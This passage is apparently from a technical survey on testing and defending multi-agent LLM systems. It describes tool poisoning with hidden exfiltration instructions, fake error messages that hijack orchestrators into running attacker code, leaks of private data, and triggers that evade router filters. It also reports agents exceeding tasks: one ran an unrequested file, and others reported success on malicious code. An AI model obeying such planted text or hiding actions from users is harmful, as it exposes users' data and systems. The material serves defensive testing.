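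The experiment also found that telling the agent to keep data private gave almost no protection once it had chosen a malicious tool. Each agent held a made-up customer profile with 11 personal details, which its system prompt marked as private. The malicious tools listed those details as inputs. GPT-4o-mini invoked 81.4% of the targeted tools, and the leakage score, which measures how closely the leaked text matched the details in the profile, was 81.1%.

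A warning in the system prompt to reject suspicious tools lowered success by 6 to 22 percentage points in the untargeted condition, but by less than 7 in the targeted one. The warning probably helps most when the tool doesn't fit the job well.

### Where advertising becomes an attack

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists preference manipulation as an attack and gives words such as "recommended" and "fastest" as examples. But a tool may really be the fastest, and saying so can help a supervisor choose better. Usage examples also win a tool extra tasks, yet Anthropic's MCP guidance recommends them. In *Les Dissonances*, a 2026 NDSS paper, Li, Cui and colleagues found popular, legitimate tools whose descriptions instruct the model to always use them. A ban on such phrases would remove legitimate tools and miss the polished advertisements that Wang and colleagues' judges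 failed to flag.

It is more useful to ask what information a statement gives the supervisor. If the supplier of the shop's web-search tool writes that the tool covers parcel carriers in 40 countries, someone can check the claim, which helps the supervisor if true and misleads it if false. A request to call the tool whenever possible contains no information about the tool, so there is nothing to check. An invented endorsement is false even if the tool works perfectly.

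A tester can measure how a description affects task routing without knowing the supplier's motives, though those motives matter when deciding whether to ban or sue the supplier. Someone at the shop writes a neutral description containing only facts they have verified. The tester then runs the same tasks with this version and the supplier's, keeping the tool's name and position fixed. In the earlier example, web search won 40 of 200 tasks with an accurate description and 130 with a manipulated one. The shop's policy determines whether the extra 90 are acceptable. The shop might accept the change if the tasks moved between two search tools that are equally good and cost the same, but it would object if refund disputes were among them.

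### Descriptions that control other tools

A malicious description can do harm even if the supervisor never picks the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) introduced the term tool poisoning for instructions hidden in a tool's description. It listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the affected providers. The programmer Simon Willison explains one example, a calculator that adds two numbers but has an extra text input. Its description contains instructions for the model to read a private file, put the contents in that input, and not mention this to the user. The calculator still returns the correct sum to the user while the attacker receives the file's contents.

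In that example, the model has to call the malicious tool. In shadowing, the malicious tool's description changes how the model uses a different tool, which may come from a server the user trusts. *MindGuard* (2025) distinguishes cases where the model calls a legitimate tool unrelated to the user's request from cases where it calls the right tool with altered inputs. The malicious tool doesn't have to run in either case, so a permission system that monitors its actions has nothing to block.

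The tests described so far can miss attacks that change a call's inputs but not its destination. Suppose an attacker writes in a web-search tool's description that the shop now pays refunds into a certain account. When a customer asks for a refund, the supervisor correctly picks the billing agent but gives it the attacker's account, and the money goes there. The route is the same as in the clean run, so a tester has to compare the inputs of each call as well as its destination.

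Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 7, 2025) demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to both a trusted WhatsApp server and an untrusted server. The untrusted server used the agent to extract the user's message history. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this, because it protects messages as they travel between phones and the agent reads them after decryption. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work on other agents.

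*mcp tool poisoning* (2025) describes how a supplier could change a tool's description after it has been approved. The supplier waits until a useful tool is popular, then injects instructions into its description, and the user may not notice. To test for this, the shop can run its own MCP server, approve a tool on it, and then change one sentence of the description. If the supervisor receives the new text without a new approval, a real supplier could also change a description unchecked.

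Some poisoned descriptions take effect only after a trigger appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) explains how a description can instruct the model to send the attacker the whole conversation as soon as the user types a chosen phrase. The trigger can be an ordinary "thank you", or text that looks like a password or a bank account number. A test of 200 short tasks might never include it, so behavioural tests alone can't clear a tool from an unknown supplier. Someone also has to read the full text the model receives, including the description of each input.

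### Tools that offer to help another tool

Some of the malicious tools in Li and colleagues' study compete with legitimate ones, but the main attack uses a companion tool. This tool is described as a way to prepare a popular tool's inputs or check its outputs, so the agent calls both. The researchers call the threat Cross-Tool Harvesting and Polluting because the companion tool can collect or corrupt the task's data.

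One popular tool finds financial news but needs a company's stock-market ticker rather than its name. The researchers added a tool that they described as converting names to tickers, and the agent called it first even though the underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, could already supply the tickers. They described another tool as validating financial data, but it raised every stock price by 10%. The shop's equivalent would be a tool described as checking tracking numbers before the orders agent looks them up. It would receive every customer's tracking number and could swap one for another.

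To measure how common the weakness is, Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord. For each legitimate tool, Chord writes two malicious companions, one meant to run before the tool and one meant to run after it. For each companion, it creates five suitable queries and runs an agent on each. If fewer than three of the five runs succeed, Chord rewrites the companion's description and tries again. Further rounds test whether the companion can obtain data or alter the result.

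Out of 281 tools from the developer frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex, the researchers were able to set up and run 66. Most of the others needed a paid account or a complicated environment. These are the numbers of tools for which an attack worked:

| Attack | Companion runs before | Companion runs after | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent calls the companion | 47 | 35 | 50 |
| Companion obtains data | 45 | 31 | 48 |
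| Companion alters the result | 35 | 25 | 45 |

A tool counts as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of the five runs in either position. This is a low bar, because an attack with a 10% chance of success per run would pass it about 65% of the time, even without any rewriting. The typical success rate was much higher, however. Among the vulnerable tools, the median rate at which the agent called the companion was 100% when the companion ran first. When the companion ran second, the median was 60% for LangChain tools and 80% for LlamaIndex tools. Altering results was less reliable, and half of the tools vulnerable to it had a success rate of at least 40%.

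Stronger models were misled more often. The agent called a companion designed to run first in 25.9% of attempts with Llama 4 Scout, 57.9% with GPT-OSS 120B and 75.2% with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues explain that a model has to understand how two tools work together before it can be misled about it, and Llama 4 Scout often produced invalid calls. But they used GPT-4o to write the companions, which may have made GPT-4o especially likely to call them. A fair comparison would use new companions written for each model.

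Four add-on defences made no clear difference. On a sample of ten tools with five attempts each, the rate for companions that run first was 78% without a defence and 60% to 77% with one. For companions that run second, it was 73% without a defence and 57% to 79% with one. With so small a sample, most of these differences could be chance. Two of the defences look for injected instructions in what tools return, or mark that text as untrusted. The companions' replies look like ordinary results, so such defences have little to detect.

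The researchers also attacked two systems designed to contain untrusted tools. IsolateGPT keeps tools apart and asks the user before one can read another's data. In all ten trials, IsolateGPT put a malicious fare calculator straight after a legitimate taxi tool. The user would still see a permission request, but it would look reasonable. ACE plans a task before it looks at the available tools, then matches each step to one of them. In this test, the malicious tool competed with the legitimate taxi tool and won every time because its description was closer to the wording of the planned step.

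A test for this weakness has to compare complete transcripts with those of a clean run, because the sign of an attack is an extra call that the clean run doesn't contain. In the parcel example, the orders agent still receives and answers the question, so a tester who records only the final specialist would count no misroutes.

### Labels that name the model behind an agent

A description may also state which model runs an agent, and an attacker can falsify that. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with newer models than the tool studies used, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Its benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four agents to delegate work to. One has a harmful or careless goal, such as running a poisoned script without checking it, and the other three follow the user's wishes. Each agent's label may show its real model, a different model,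 a false tier (frontier or cheaper) or a false family. A false family label misstates whether the agent comes from the same developer's line of models as the orchestrator.

The benchmark has 1,890 tasks, made from 30 risky situations with 63 variations each. Mao and colleagues ran them on 16 systems, which combine eight orchestrator models with three harnesses, the software that connects an orchestrator to its agents. They kept 27,826 valid runs. These results are from the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness:

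| False label | What happened to the risky agent | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | The orchestrator received its answer | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | It was given some of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Family | Its answer determined the action taken | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model | It was given some of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier | The orchestrator called it first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
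| Tier | It carried out the action | 14.6% | 18.5% |

The near-tripling in the first row is the paper's most striking result, but it is hard to reconcile with the second row. With true family labels, the risky agent got work in 62.3% of tasks, but its answer reached the orchestrator in only 25.9%. The increases of 7 to 15 points in the other family and model rows are a more reliable guide to the size of the effect.

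Even those may not be due to the labels alone. The 63 variations combine seven ways of labelling the agents, three goals for the risky agent and three rules about how many agents to consult (7 × 3 × 3), so each combination used only one of the benchmark's four groups of underlying models. In the paper's examples, the group changes along with the label. A tester can avoid this by keeping the same four agents and swapping only the names the supervisor sees.

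Mao and colleagues also examined whether orchestrators changed course when another agent contradicted the risky one. Across the 16 systems, orchestrators still followed the risky answer in 72.0% of these cases on average. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 48.6% of cases under OpenCode and Kimi-K3 in 92.0%. The risky agent kept control after a contradiction in 760 runs, only about 3% of the total, because agents seldom disagreed openly. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96.

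The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator consulted all four agents and changed its decision before any agent acted, compared with 56.5% when it changed its decision afterwards. Orchestrators still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of cases after a correction from the same model family, but in only 3.3% after one from a different family. A shop that has one agent check another's refunds should therefore require the check before the payment, and might do better with a checker from a different developer.

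Three defences, tested only with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator, gave mixed results. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three harnesses, but the end-of-task harm score got slightly worse in two of them. Forcing a check before any action improved most measures in OpenCode and Pi but made most of them worse in OpenClaw, where the orchestrator often never saw the safer answers. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the end-of-task harm score in all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode. A verified label confirms which model is running, but an agent on a genuine, well-known model can still have a poisoned script in its instructions.

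## Testing whether messages and retrieved content can redirect a running task

A supervisor can assign a task correctly at the start and still misroute it later, because it decides where to send the task again after every reply from a specialist. An attacker who can put text in a web page, file or database record only needs a specialist to read it and pass it on to the supervisor.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant why a parcel is late. The supervisor uses the web-search tool to look up the carrier's service notices, but an attacker has posted a false notice that the carrier releases tracking details only after the shop confirms the customer's payment card. If the tool returns this claim as fact, the supervisor may call the billing agent, even though the customer never mentioned billing.

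### How a false error message leads to the wrong agent

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this control-flow hijacking. The paper distinguishes the data that agents return, such as the text of a document, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, which the orchestrator uses to decide what happens next. The attack hides false metadata in the data. Because the orchestrator receives both as text, it may mistake a line in an attacker's document for a report on the state of the task.

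Their simplest case starts with a user who asks what a file contains:

1. The orchestrator asks the file-reading agent to open the file.
2. The file's text imitates a permission error and claims that the file must be run as a program before anyone can read it.
3. The file-reading agent returns this text as its result.
4. The orchestrator concludes that reading has failed and asks the code-running agent to run the file.
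5. The file contains a program that gives the attacker remote control of the user's computer.

A clean run needs only the file-reading agent. The hijacked transcript matches the clean one until the planted text arrives, after which the attacker's text determines the calls.

In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted component that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. The file-reading agent is one even though it reports accurately, because the orchestrator trusts its own agent's report more than a stranger's file. Ignoring errors would be a poor fix, since real permission errors are common and an orchestrator is useful partly because it tries something else when a step fails.

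### How often the hijacking worked

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They altered the code-running agent so that it wrote a marker to a file instead of running the attacker's program. The shop could do the same by replacing its refund function with one that only records the request.

The main test used a web page whose fake error message led the system to download a file and then run it. Each model's figure below comes from about 60 runs across three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request. The last column gives the success rate of standard prompt injections aimed at the same harmful result.

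| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not reported |
| AutoGen, round-robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not run | Not run | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The paper's headline range of 45% to 64% probably understates these results. It reports averages of 58%, 64% and 58% for the three AutoGen orchestrators, but its figures for individual models average 67%, 70% and 77%. The paper seems to have swapped the reported averages with those for files on the user's computer.

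With local files, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on AutoGen and CrewAI, but hardly ever on MetaGPT. On AutoGen, a web page that held both the false error and the program worked about 20% of the time. A screenshot of the original page, with no machine-readable text, worked about 30% of the time, so a filter that reads only text would miss some attacks.

Not all of these successes are misroutes. AutoGen's round-robin orchestrator calls its agents in a fixed order, so the code-running agent gets a turn whatever the file contains. The results for Magentic-One, Selector and CrewAI are more relevant to routing because in those systems a central orchestrator picks the next agent.

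CrewAI can also hold data about the user, so Triedman and colleagues tried to make it collect personal details and send them to the attacker. With GPT-4o in every role, this worked 37% of the time when the attack came from a local file and 27% when it came from a web page. Getting CrewAI to run the attacker's program had worked 68% and 62% of the time, respectively. The researchers think the data theft succeeded less often because it takes more steps.

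All four models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how a system built on current models would behave.

### False facts compared with planted orders

Triedman and colleagues conclude that hijacking exploits a weakness that ordinary indirect prompt injection doesn't. Their comparison is weak evidence for this, because the standard injections were open orders to do something dangerous, while the hijacking text presented the dangerous step as necessary for the user's request. The hijacking text also contained instructions, so it is itself an indirect prompt injection. The difference in success may come mostly from its more plausible reason for the dangerous step.

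Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, made a better-controlled comparison. They built 90 cases in which an agent does office work, maintains software or settles marketplace disputes. Within each case, they kept the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome the same and changed only the reason the planted text gave. In one case, the order record authorises a refund of $899.99 and the buyer's evidence argues for $1,074.99. These are the average success rates across five models, with no defence in place:

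| What the planted text tries to change | How it might justify the larger refund | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds repair costs | 21.2% |
| The actions available | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% |
| The current state | The authorised total is the larger amount | 18.6% |
| The goal | A plain request to pay the larger amount | 15.0% |
| The expected consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% |
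| The meaning of a figure | The displayed amount leaves out an allowance | 12.4% |

The false permission error is closest to the second row, since it misstates which actions are available. Such claims succeeded only four percentage points more often than plain requests, a much smaller gap than Triedman and colleagues found. Still, a test that used only planted orders would miss several kinds of text that work better.

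Models also seem less likely to recognize false facts as manipulation. When they resisted a planted goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly identified the text as manipulation 69% of the time and GLM-5 did so 38% of the time. Both did this least often when the text misstated the current state or the meaning of a figure.

### Why an agent's refusal may not protect the system

When Triedman and colleagues directly asked systems running on GPT-4o to give an outsider remote control, the systems refused 72% of the time and never complied. In the web attack, GPT-4o systems ran the attacker's program 58% to 90% of the time. The model's safety training had prepared it to recognise openly harmful requests, but the attack split the harm into steps that looked routine.

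Even when one agent recognises the danger, its refusal is only a message in the conversation, and other agents can still run the code. In one AutoGen run, started by one of the few standard injections that succeeded, the coding agent refused to help and warned the user. The file-reading agent then wrote an example of the dangerous command, with a note not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

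A refusal protects the system only if something makes the task stop. Otherwise the orchestrator may treat it like any other failed step and try another way to complete the task. The shop could test this by having the billing agent refuse a refund and checking whether the supervisor rewords the request or tries to issue the refund through another agent.

In one of Triedman and colleagues' clean runs, the system described a harmless file, then explored the folder without being asked, found an attack file that the researchers kept there, and ran it. Testers should store attack files where the system can't reach them during clean runs.

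### A weak specialist can hide an attack from a strong orchestrator

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) studied an orchestrator with two specialist agents, one that queries a staff database and one that sends emails. The database had a public table and a private table of social security numbers that only privileged users could read. The attacker planted text in the public table. When a privileged user asked an innocent question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent could read the planted text, fetch the private numbers and get the orchestrator to have the email agent send them to the attacker. The access controls worked as designed, because the request came from a user entitled to read the data.

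The researchers ran each model 3,000 times, using ten attacks in two versions. The table shows the average number of user questions it took to cause one leak. The ranges cover three database sizes.

| Model in every role | Attacker knows the database's layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks |
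| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text as suspicious. But when Naik and colleagues used that model only as the orchestrator, with GPT-4.1 mini as the specialists, data leaked about once every 6 to 16 questions, almost as often as when GPT-4.1 mini ran everything. The database agent had paraphrased the planted text, removing the signs that would have alerted the orchestrator. Leaks were rare or absent when GPT-4.1 mini was the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 ran the specialists.

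In use, the supervisor sees the specialists' wording rather than the attacker's, so a team that tests it by pasting in an attacker's raw text may get a reassuring result that doesn't hold in practice. The test has to go through the real specialists, including the cheapest one.

Claude's success in avoiding leaks also depended on where the planted text told it to send the data. In a version without the email agent, the text asked for the private data to be copied into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 did this about once every 78 to 500 questions, depending on the size of the database. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to distrust unfamiliar email addresses in particular. Even one leak per 500 questions could matter, since 100 employees each asking one question a day would ask 500 in five days.

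### Reaching a chosen specialist through the chat

A malicious user can also steer the task with ordinary chat messages. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes such attacks on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building systems of cooperating agents. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection for such systems.

Bedrock assigns work in one of two modes. In Supervisor Mode, a supervisor reads every request and delegates parts of it. In Supervisor with Routing Mode, a lightweight router sends simple requests straight to a specialist and complicated or ambiguous ones to the supervisor. An attacker who knows the mode can tailor a message to the component that will read it.

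Unit 42's attack had four stages:

1. **Finding the mode.** The router and the supervisor work from different standard prompts. The researchers wrote one message that would produce a different reply depending on which of them read it.
2. **Finding the specialists.** They asked a question too broad for any single specialist, so that it would reach the supervisor in either mode. The supervisor's instructions told it not to reveal its agents, but it described what each could do when they asked in general terms.
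3. **Reaching the chosen specialist.** In Supervisor Mode, they described the specialist they wanted and asked the supervisor to pass on their text unchanged. In the routing mode, mentioning the specialist's subject was enough.
4. **Using it.** They got one specialist to paraphrase its instructions and another to describe its tools and the inputs those tools accept. They also made a solar-panel agent create a fraudulent support ticket that awarded the attacker a refund and free credits.

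Unit 42 attacked one of Amazon's public teaching examples, an energy-management assistant with a supervisor agent and three specialist agents. Every agent used Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts. Unit 42 had not turned on Bedrock's Guardrails, which filter inputs and outputs, or its pre-processing stage, which checks requests before the agents see them. When it turned on the Guardrail for prompt attacks, every attack it had demonstrated failed. Unit 42, which worked with Amazon's security team, confirmed that both protections block these attacks when developers configure them properly, and it found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

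The study gives no success rates, and it doesn't report whether the researchers reworded their messages to try to get past the Guardrail. It does show that a specialist can't rely on the supervisor to have checked a request. If the shop put a router in front of its supervisor, a customer who mentioned billing might reach the billing agent directly. The tester should check whether that agent still requires a delivery record before it issues a refund.

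### Errors that move an agent to a more powerful tool

An error can also change which tool an agent uses. When a website made Claude Opus 5's restricted browsing tool fail, the agent switched to a more powerful tool and downloaded the attacker's file in six of eight runs, according to *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, September 2026), written by a developer of agent defences. The malicious code did not run in any run, although the researcher who discovered the original attack had reported success rates of 60% to 80%.

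An attack with a 60% success rate has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing eight times in a row, so the recreated version was probably weaker or the conditions were different. The change of tool matters more for routing. The model protected itself by inspecting the files it had downloaded, but by then it had already left the restricted tool.

A tester can look for this weakness without writing an attack by making each restricted tool return ordinary timeouts and permission errors, then recording what the agent calls next. If the supervisor responds to a timeout from the shop's orders agent by trying to find the customer's address through the billing agent, an attacker who can cause timeouts can cause that call.

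### What injection benchmarks record

Most benchmarks for agent injection measure whether the attacker achieved a particular result, which may happen several steps after the orchestrator chooses the wrong tool or agent.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the best-known benchmarks, which simulates email, banking, travel and messaging. It measures the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and how often it carries out the attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that code determines whether an attack succeeded by checking the simulated environment after the run, for example to see whether money moved. If planted text only makes the agent search the inbox needlessly, AgentDojo doesn't count the attack as successful.

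Checks written in code have an advantage over a language model acting as judge because, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, a successful injection might also hijack the judge. Triedman and colleagues tried using GPT-4o mini to classify their logs but abandoned it because it missed too many successful attacks.

Other benchmarks measure the agent's tool calls. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the attacker's target text appears in the inputs of an action, which it describes as the same test used by the older benchmark InjecAgent. *DefenseComposer* (2026) separately logs every call that could change something outside the agent, because an attack may cause such a call without reaching its exact goal. A logged call may not be the result of an attack, since the user's own task may require the same kind of call.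 *NetInjectBench* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, comes closest to measuring routing. It records the selected tool, its inputs and the final action, and uses mock tools to focus the test on selection. The three models it tests have 7 or 8 billion parameters each, which makes them much smaller than those behind most commercial agents.

Public competitions focus on harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants try to make agents leak private data, destroy files or make unintended payments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest with 13 models on Gray Swan's platform. Participants could see how a model responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, so a success rate per submission would leave out many attempts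 that had visibly failed.

| Benchmark or study | What counts as success | Does it record a wrong choice of tool or agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | The attacker's goal is met | No |
| *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* | The attacker's text appears in an action's inputs | Only if the call contains that text |
| Naik and colleagues | The right data reaches the attacker's address | No |
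| Zhang, Bertran and colleagues | A specified harmful change appears in an action or answer | Rarely relevant, because most attacks use the expected tool |
| *DefenseComposer* | The attacker's exact goal is met | Partly, by logging calls that can change something |
| *NetInjectBench* | Based on the tool call and final action | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues | Separate scores for delegation and final harm | Yes, for agents |

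Tests that measure only final harm can miss a lot of interference. In one of Naik and colleagues' tests, planted text cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on users' questions from 100% to 76%, but data leaked in only about 4% of runs. The remaining failures could have been wrong delegations, refusals or muddled answers, but the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them.

Recording only the choice of tool misses attacks that change a call's inputs instead, as in the inflated refund case. A log of tool names would show almost none of the attacks measured by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, which had success rates of 23% for DeepSeek V3.1, 21% for Claude Sonnet 4, 17% for Kimi K2.5, 13% for GLM-5 and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

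Mao and colleagues' September 2026 study of misleading agent labels measured delegation separately from harm. The table shows how often each orchestrator still acted on the risky agent's answer after another agent had contradicted it, and a score for the harm at the end of the task (higher is worse). All eight systems used the OpenCode harness.

| Orchestrator | Acted on the contradicted answer | Final harm score |
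|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.6% | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.1% | 27.6 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 31.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | 17.9 |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.7% | 17.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | 34.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.0% | 12.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 13.6 |

The two Kimi models had the lowest harm scores and the worst records on contradicted answers. The middle column covers only the small share of runs with an open contradiction, so the models' exact order may not be reliable. But a low harm score doesn't guarantee that the orchestrator gave the work to the right agent.

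### Measuring each step of a redirect

The shop can avoid these blind spots by recording how far each attack gets. Suppose a tester plants the false carrier notice and asks 200 questions about late parcels, none of which led to the billing agent in the clean run.

| Step reached | Tasks | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Web search returns the planted notice | 180 | 90% |
| The text given to the supervisor presents it as a fact | 120 | 67% |
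| The supervisor calls the billing agent | 60 | 50% |
| The billing agent makes an unauthorised change | 12 | 20% |

The attack misroutes 30% of the tasks and does lasting harm in 6%. The harm rate is lower because the billing agent rejects most of the misrouted requests. If the shop later gave that agent more powers or removed one of its checks, the harm rate could rise towards 30% even if the supervisor stayed the same.

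For the second step, the tester must log what the supervisor received, which may differ from what the specialists wrote. If the supervisor follows a false report, it may have ignored a correction, or the software may never have delivered one. In Mao and colleagues' study, a safer answer was visible to the orchestrator in 66% of tasks under OpenCode and 51% under Pi, but only 20% under OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started every agent the orchestrator requested.

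## Filtering inputs and watching the routes taken

A filter inspects text before it reaches the orchestrator, and a monitor examines the orchestrator's choices. The shop could add either defence without retraining its router or redesigning its supervisor.

### Filtering out text that looks unnatural

The first triggers were gibberish, so an obvious defence is to filter out queries with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts badly. For a text of n tokens,

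perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i),

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/40, the perplexity would be 40. A question about a parcel consists mostly of predictable words. A trigger adds ten tokens that rarely follow one another, which raises the average.

Shafran and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, an old model that takes little compute to run on every query. The defender measures the perplexity of some ordinary queries, sets a threshold above most of those values, and either rejects any query over the threshold or sends it to the weak model. On GSM8K, with triggers made for the similarity-ranking router, a threshold of 55 flagged 97% of attacked queries and 3% of normal ones.

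The researchers then changed the search for triggers. Instead of keeping the candidate c with the highest router score, it kept the one with the highest value of

router score − α × |perplexity(c) − ρ|,

where ρ is the average perplexity of 100 ordinary GSM8K questions and α, set to 0.01, controls how much perplexity counts. The search aims for a typical value because text with unusually low perplexity also stands out. When they tested one of the new triggers, the same threshold of 55 flagged none of the attacked queries.

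The upgrade rates in the table are averages over the four RouteLLM routers. The last column is the chance that a random attacked query has higher perplexity than a random normal one, so 50% means the filter does no better than chance.

| Questions | Upgrade rate, original triggers | Upgrade rate, new triggers | Chance of ranking a new attack higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 93% | 87% | 50–52% |
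| MMLU | 91% | 72% | 52–55% |
| GSM8K | 98% | 84% | 66–71% |

Evading the perplexity filter lowered the attacker's success rate by about 13 percentage points on average, but most attacks still got through.

Readable openings get past the filter without any special search. When Zhang and colleagues set a threshold of 224, the filter caught none of the openings that GPT-4o had written. Judging by their accuracy figures, it also flagged about 14% of normal chat queries. Having four routers vote on each query didn't help, because the same triggers worked on most of them.

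A defender could use a language model to check whether each query looks natural, or to paraphrase it to remove the trigger. Shafran and colleagues consider both impractical because they add a model call to every query, and paraphrasing may also worsen the answers. In the shop's example, routing cuts the monthly bill from $2,500 to $940, which saves 1.56 cents per query. If a filter cost more than that per query, the shop would spend more than it did without routing.

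### How RerouteGuard compares queries

Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard, a detector that learns whether two queries are of the same kind instead of judging each query alone. It works in four steps:

1. **Collecting examples.** The researchers took 11,557 chat questions that all four routers scored low. They made attacked versions by adding triggers to the front, using 50 triggers from each of three attack methods. They kept a fifth of the triggers for testing.
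2. **Labelling pairs.** Two normal queries, or two attacked ones, form a matching pair with the label 0. One of each forms a mismatched pair with the label 1. About half of the mismatched pairs contain the same question with and without a trigger, so the topic can't give the answer away.
3. **Contrastive training.** A small language model turns both queries into embeddings, and a classifier predicts the pair's label from them. Training reduces 0.65 × L₁ + 0.35 × L₂. L₁ penalises wrong labels, and L₂ falls as embeddings of the same kind move together and those of different kinds move apart.
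4. **Voting.** The detector compares each new query with four random normal queries from the training data. It blocks the new query if at least three of the four pairs look mismatched.

A check takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with 40 for the fastest of the four routers. Across three attack methods and four sets of questions, accuracy was 99% to 100%. On the chat questions, attacks that had succeeded at least 86% of the time no longer succeeded at all.

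The comparison with normal queries seems to matter, because a version trained to judge single queries flagged more than 85% of the normal questions in MMLU and GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues report an average false positive rate below 4%. The rate was about 4% on 11,421 difficult chat questions that the detector had not been trained on, and difficult questions are the ones the shop pays for a strong model to answer. The near-perfect benchmark results don't rule out a similar rate on the benchmarks, because each had at most 100 normal questions. A detector with a true rate of about 3% could still raise no false alarms in 100 questions.

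The test triggers were new, but they came from the same three methods as the training triggers, so the results provide little evidence of how well RerouteGuard would detect triggers from a new method. Tang and colleagues' attack, for example, puts its text after the query. RerouteGuard processes at most 256 tokens, so it would probably miss a suffix at the end of a long message.

### What a small false positive rate costs

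Suppose RerouteGuard caught every attack and flagged 2.5% of normal queries. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, then for each attack caught it would also flag

999 × 0.025 ≈ 25 normal queries.

At a false positive rate of 4%, the number would be 40.

The harm from these errors depends on what the shop does with flagged queries. Suppose it sends them all to the weak model. Among 100,000 monthly queries there would be 100 attacks, about 65 of which would normally have gone to the weak model. Blocking their upgrades would save at most 65 × $0.024 = $1.56 a month. But about 875 of the 35,000 queries meant for the strong model would also go to the weak one. If the weak model gets such queries wrong 20 percentage points more often, customers would receive about 175 extra wrong answers a month.

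The filter would be more useful when attacks are frequent. But sending flagged queries to the weak model would help an attacker who wanted a downgrade. The shop could instead leave the route unchanged and count the flags for each customer, since an honest customer would rarely be flagged several times.

False alarms do more damage when a filter checks tool results, because a single one can stop a whole task. With a false positive rate of 1% per result, a task with ten results would have roughly a 10% chance of being stopped. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 prompt injection detectors on harmless tool results and found false positive rates from zero to over 90%. One of the detectors, PIGuard, flagged a plain message confirming a password change and would have stopped 60% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo.

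### Objections to relying on a detector

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) object that detectors such as RerouteGuard lack certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no input within stated limits can fool them. They also say nobody has tested these detectors against adaptive attackers.

The first objection is correct, but the second does not account for a test in the RerouteGuard paper, in which Zhang and colleagues gave two attacks access to the detector's output. The attack that uses only scores failed every time. The one that uses gradients succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, depending on the router, down from at least 86% without the detector.

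The complete failure of the score-based attack is limited evidence that the detector is robust, because the attack's search measured how suspicious the trigger was alone, while the detector would receive the trigger and the query together. The researchers also did not test an adaptive version of the readable openings, because that method normally uses no feedback. An attacker could still have a language model write 100 openings and keep those that get past the detector. A team evaluating RerouteGuard should try this first, since it needs no access to the detector's internals.

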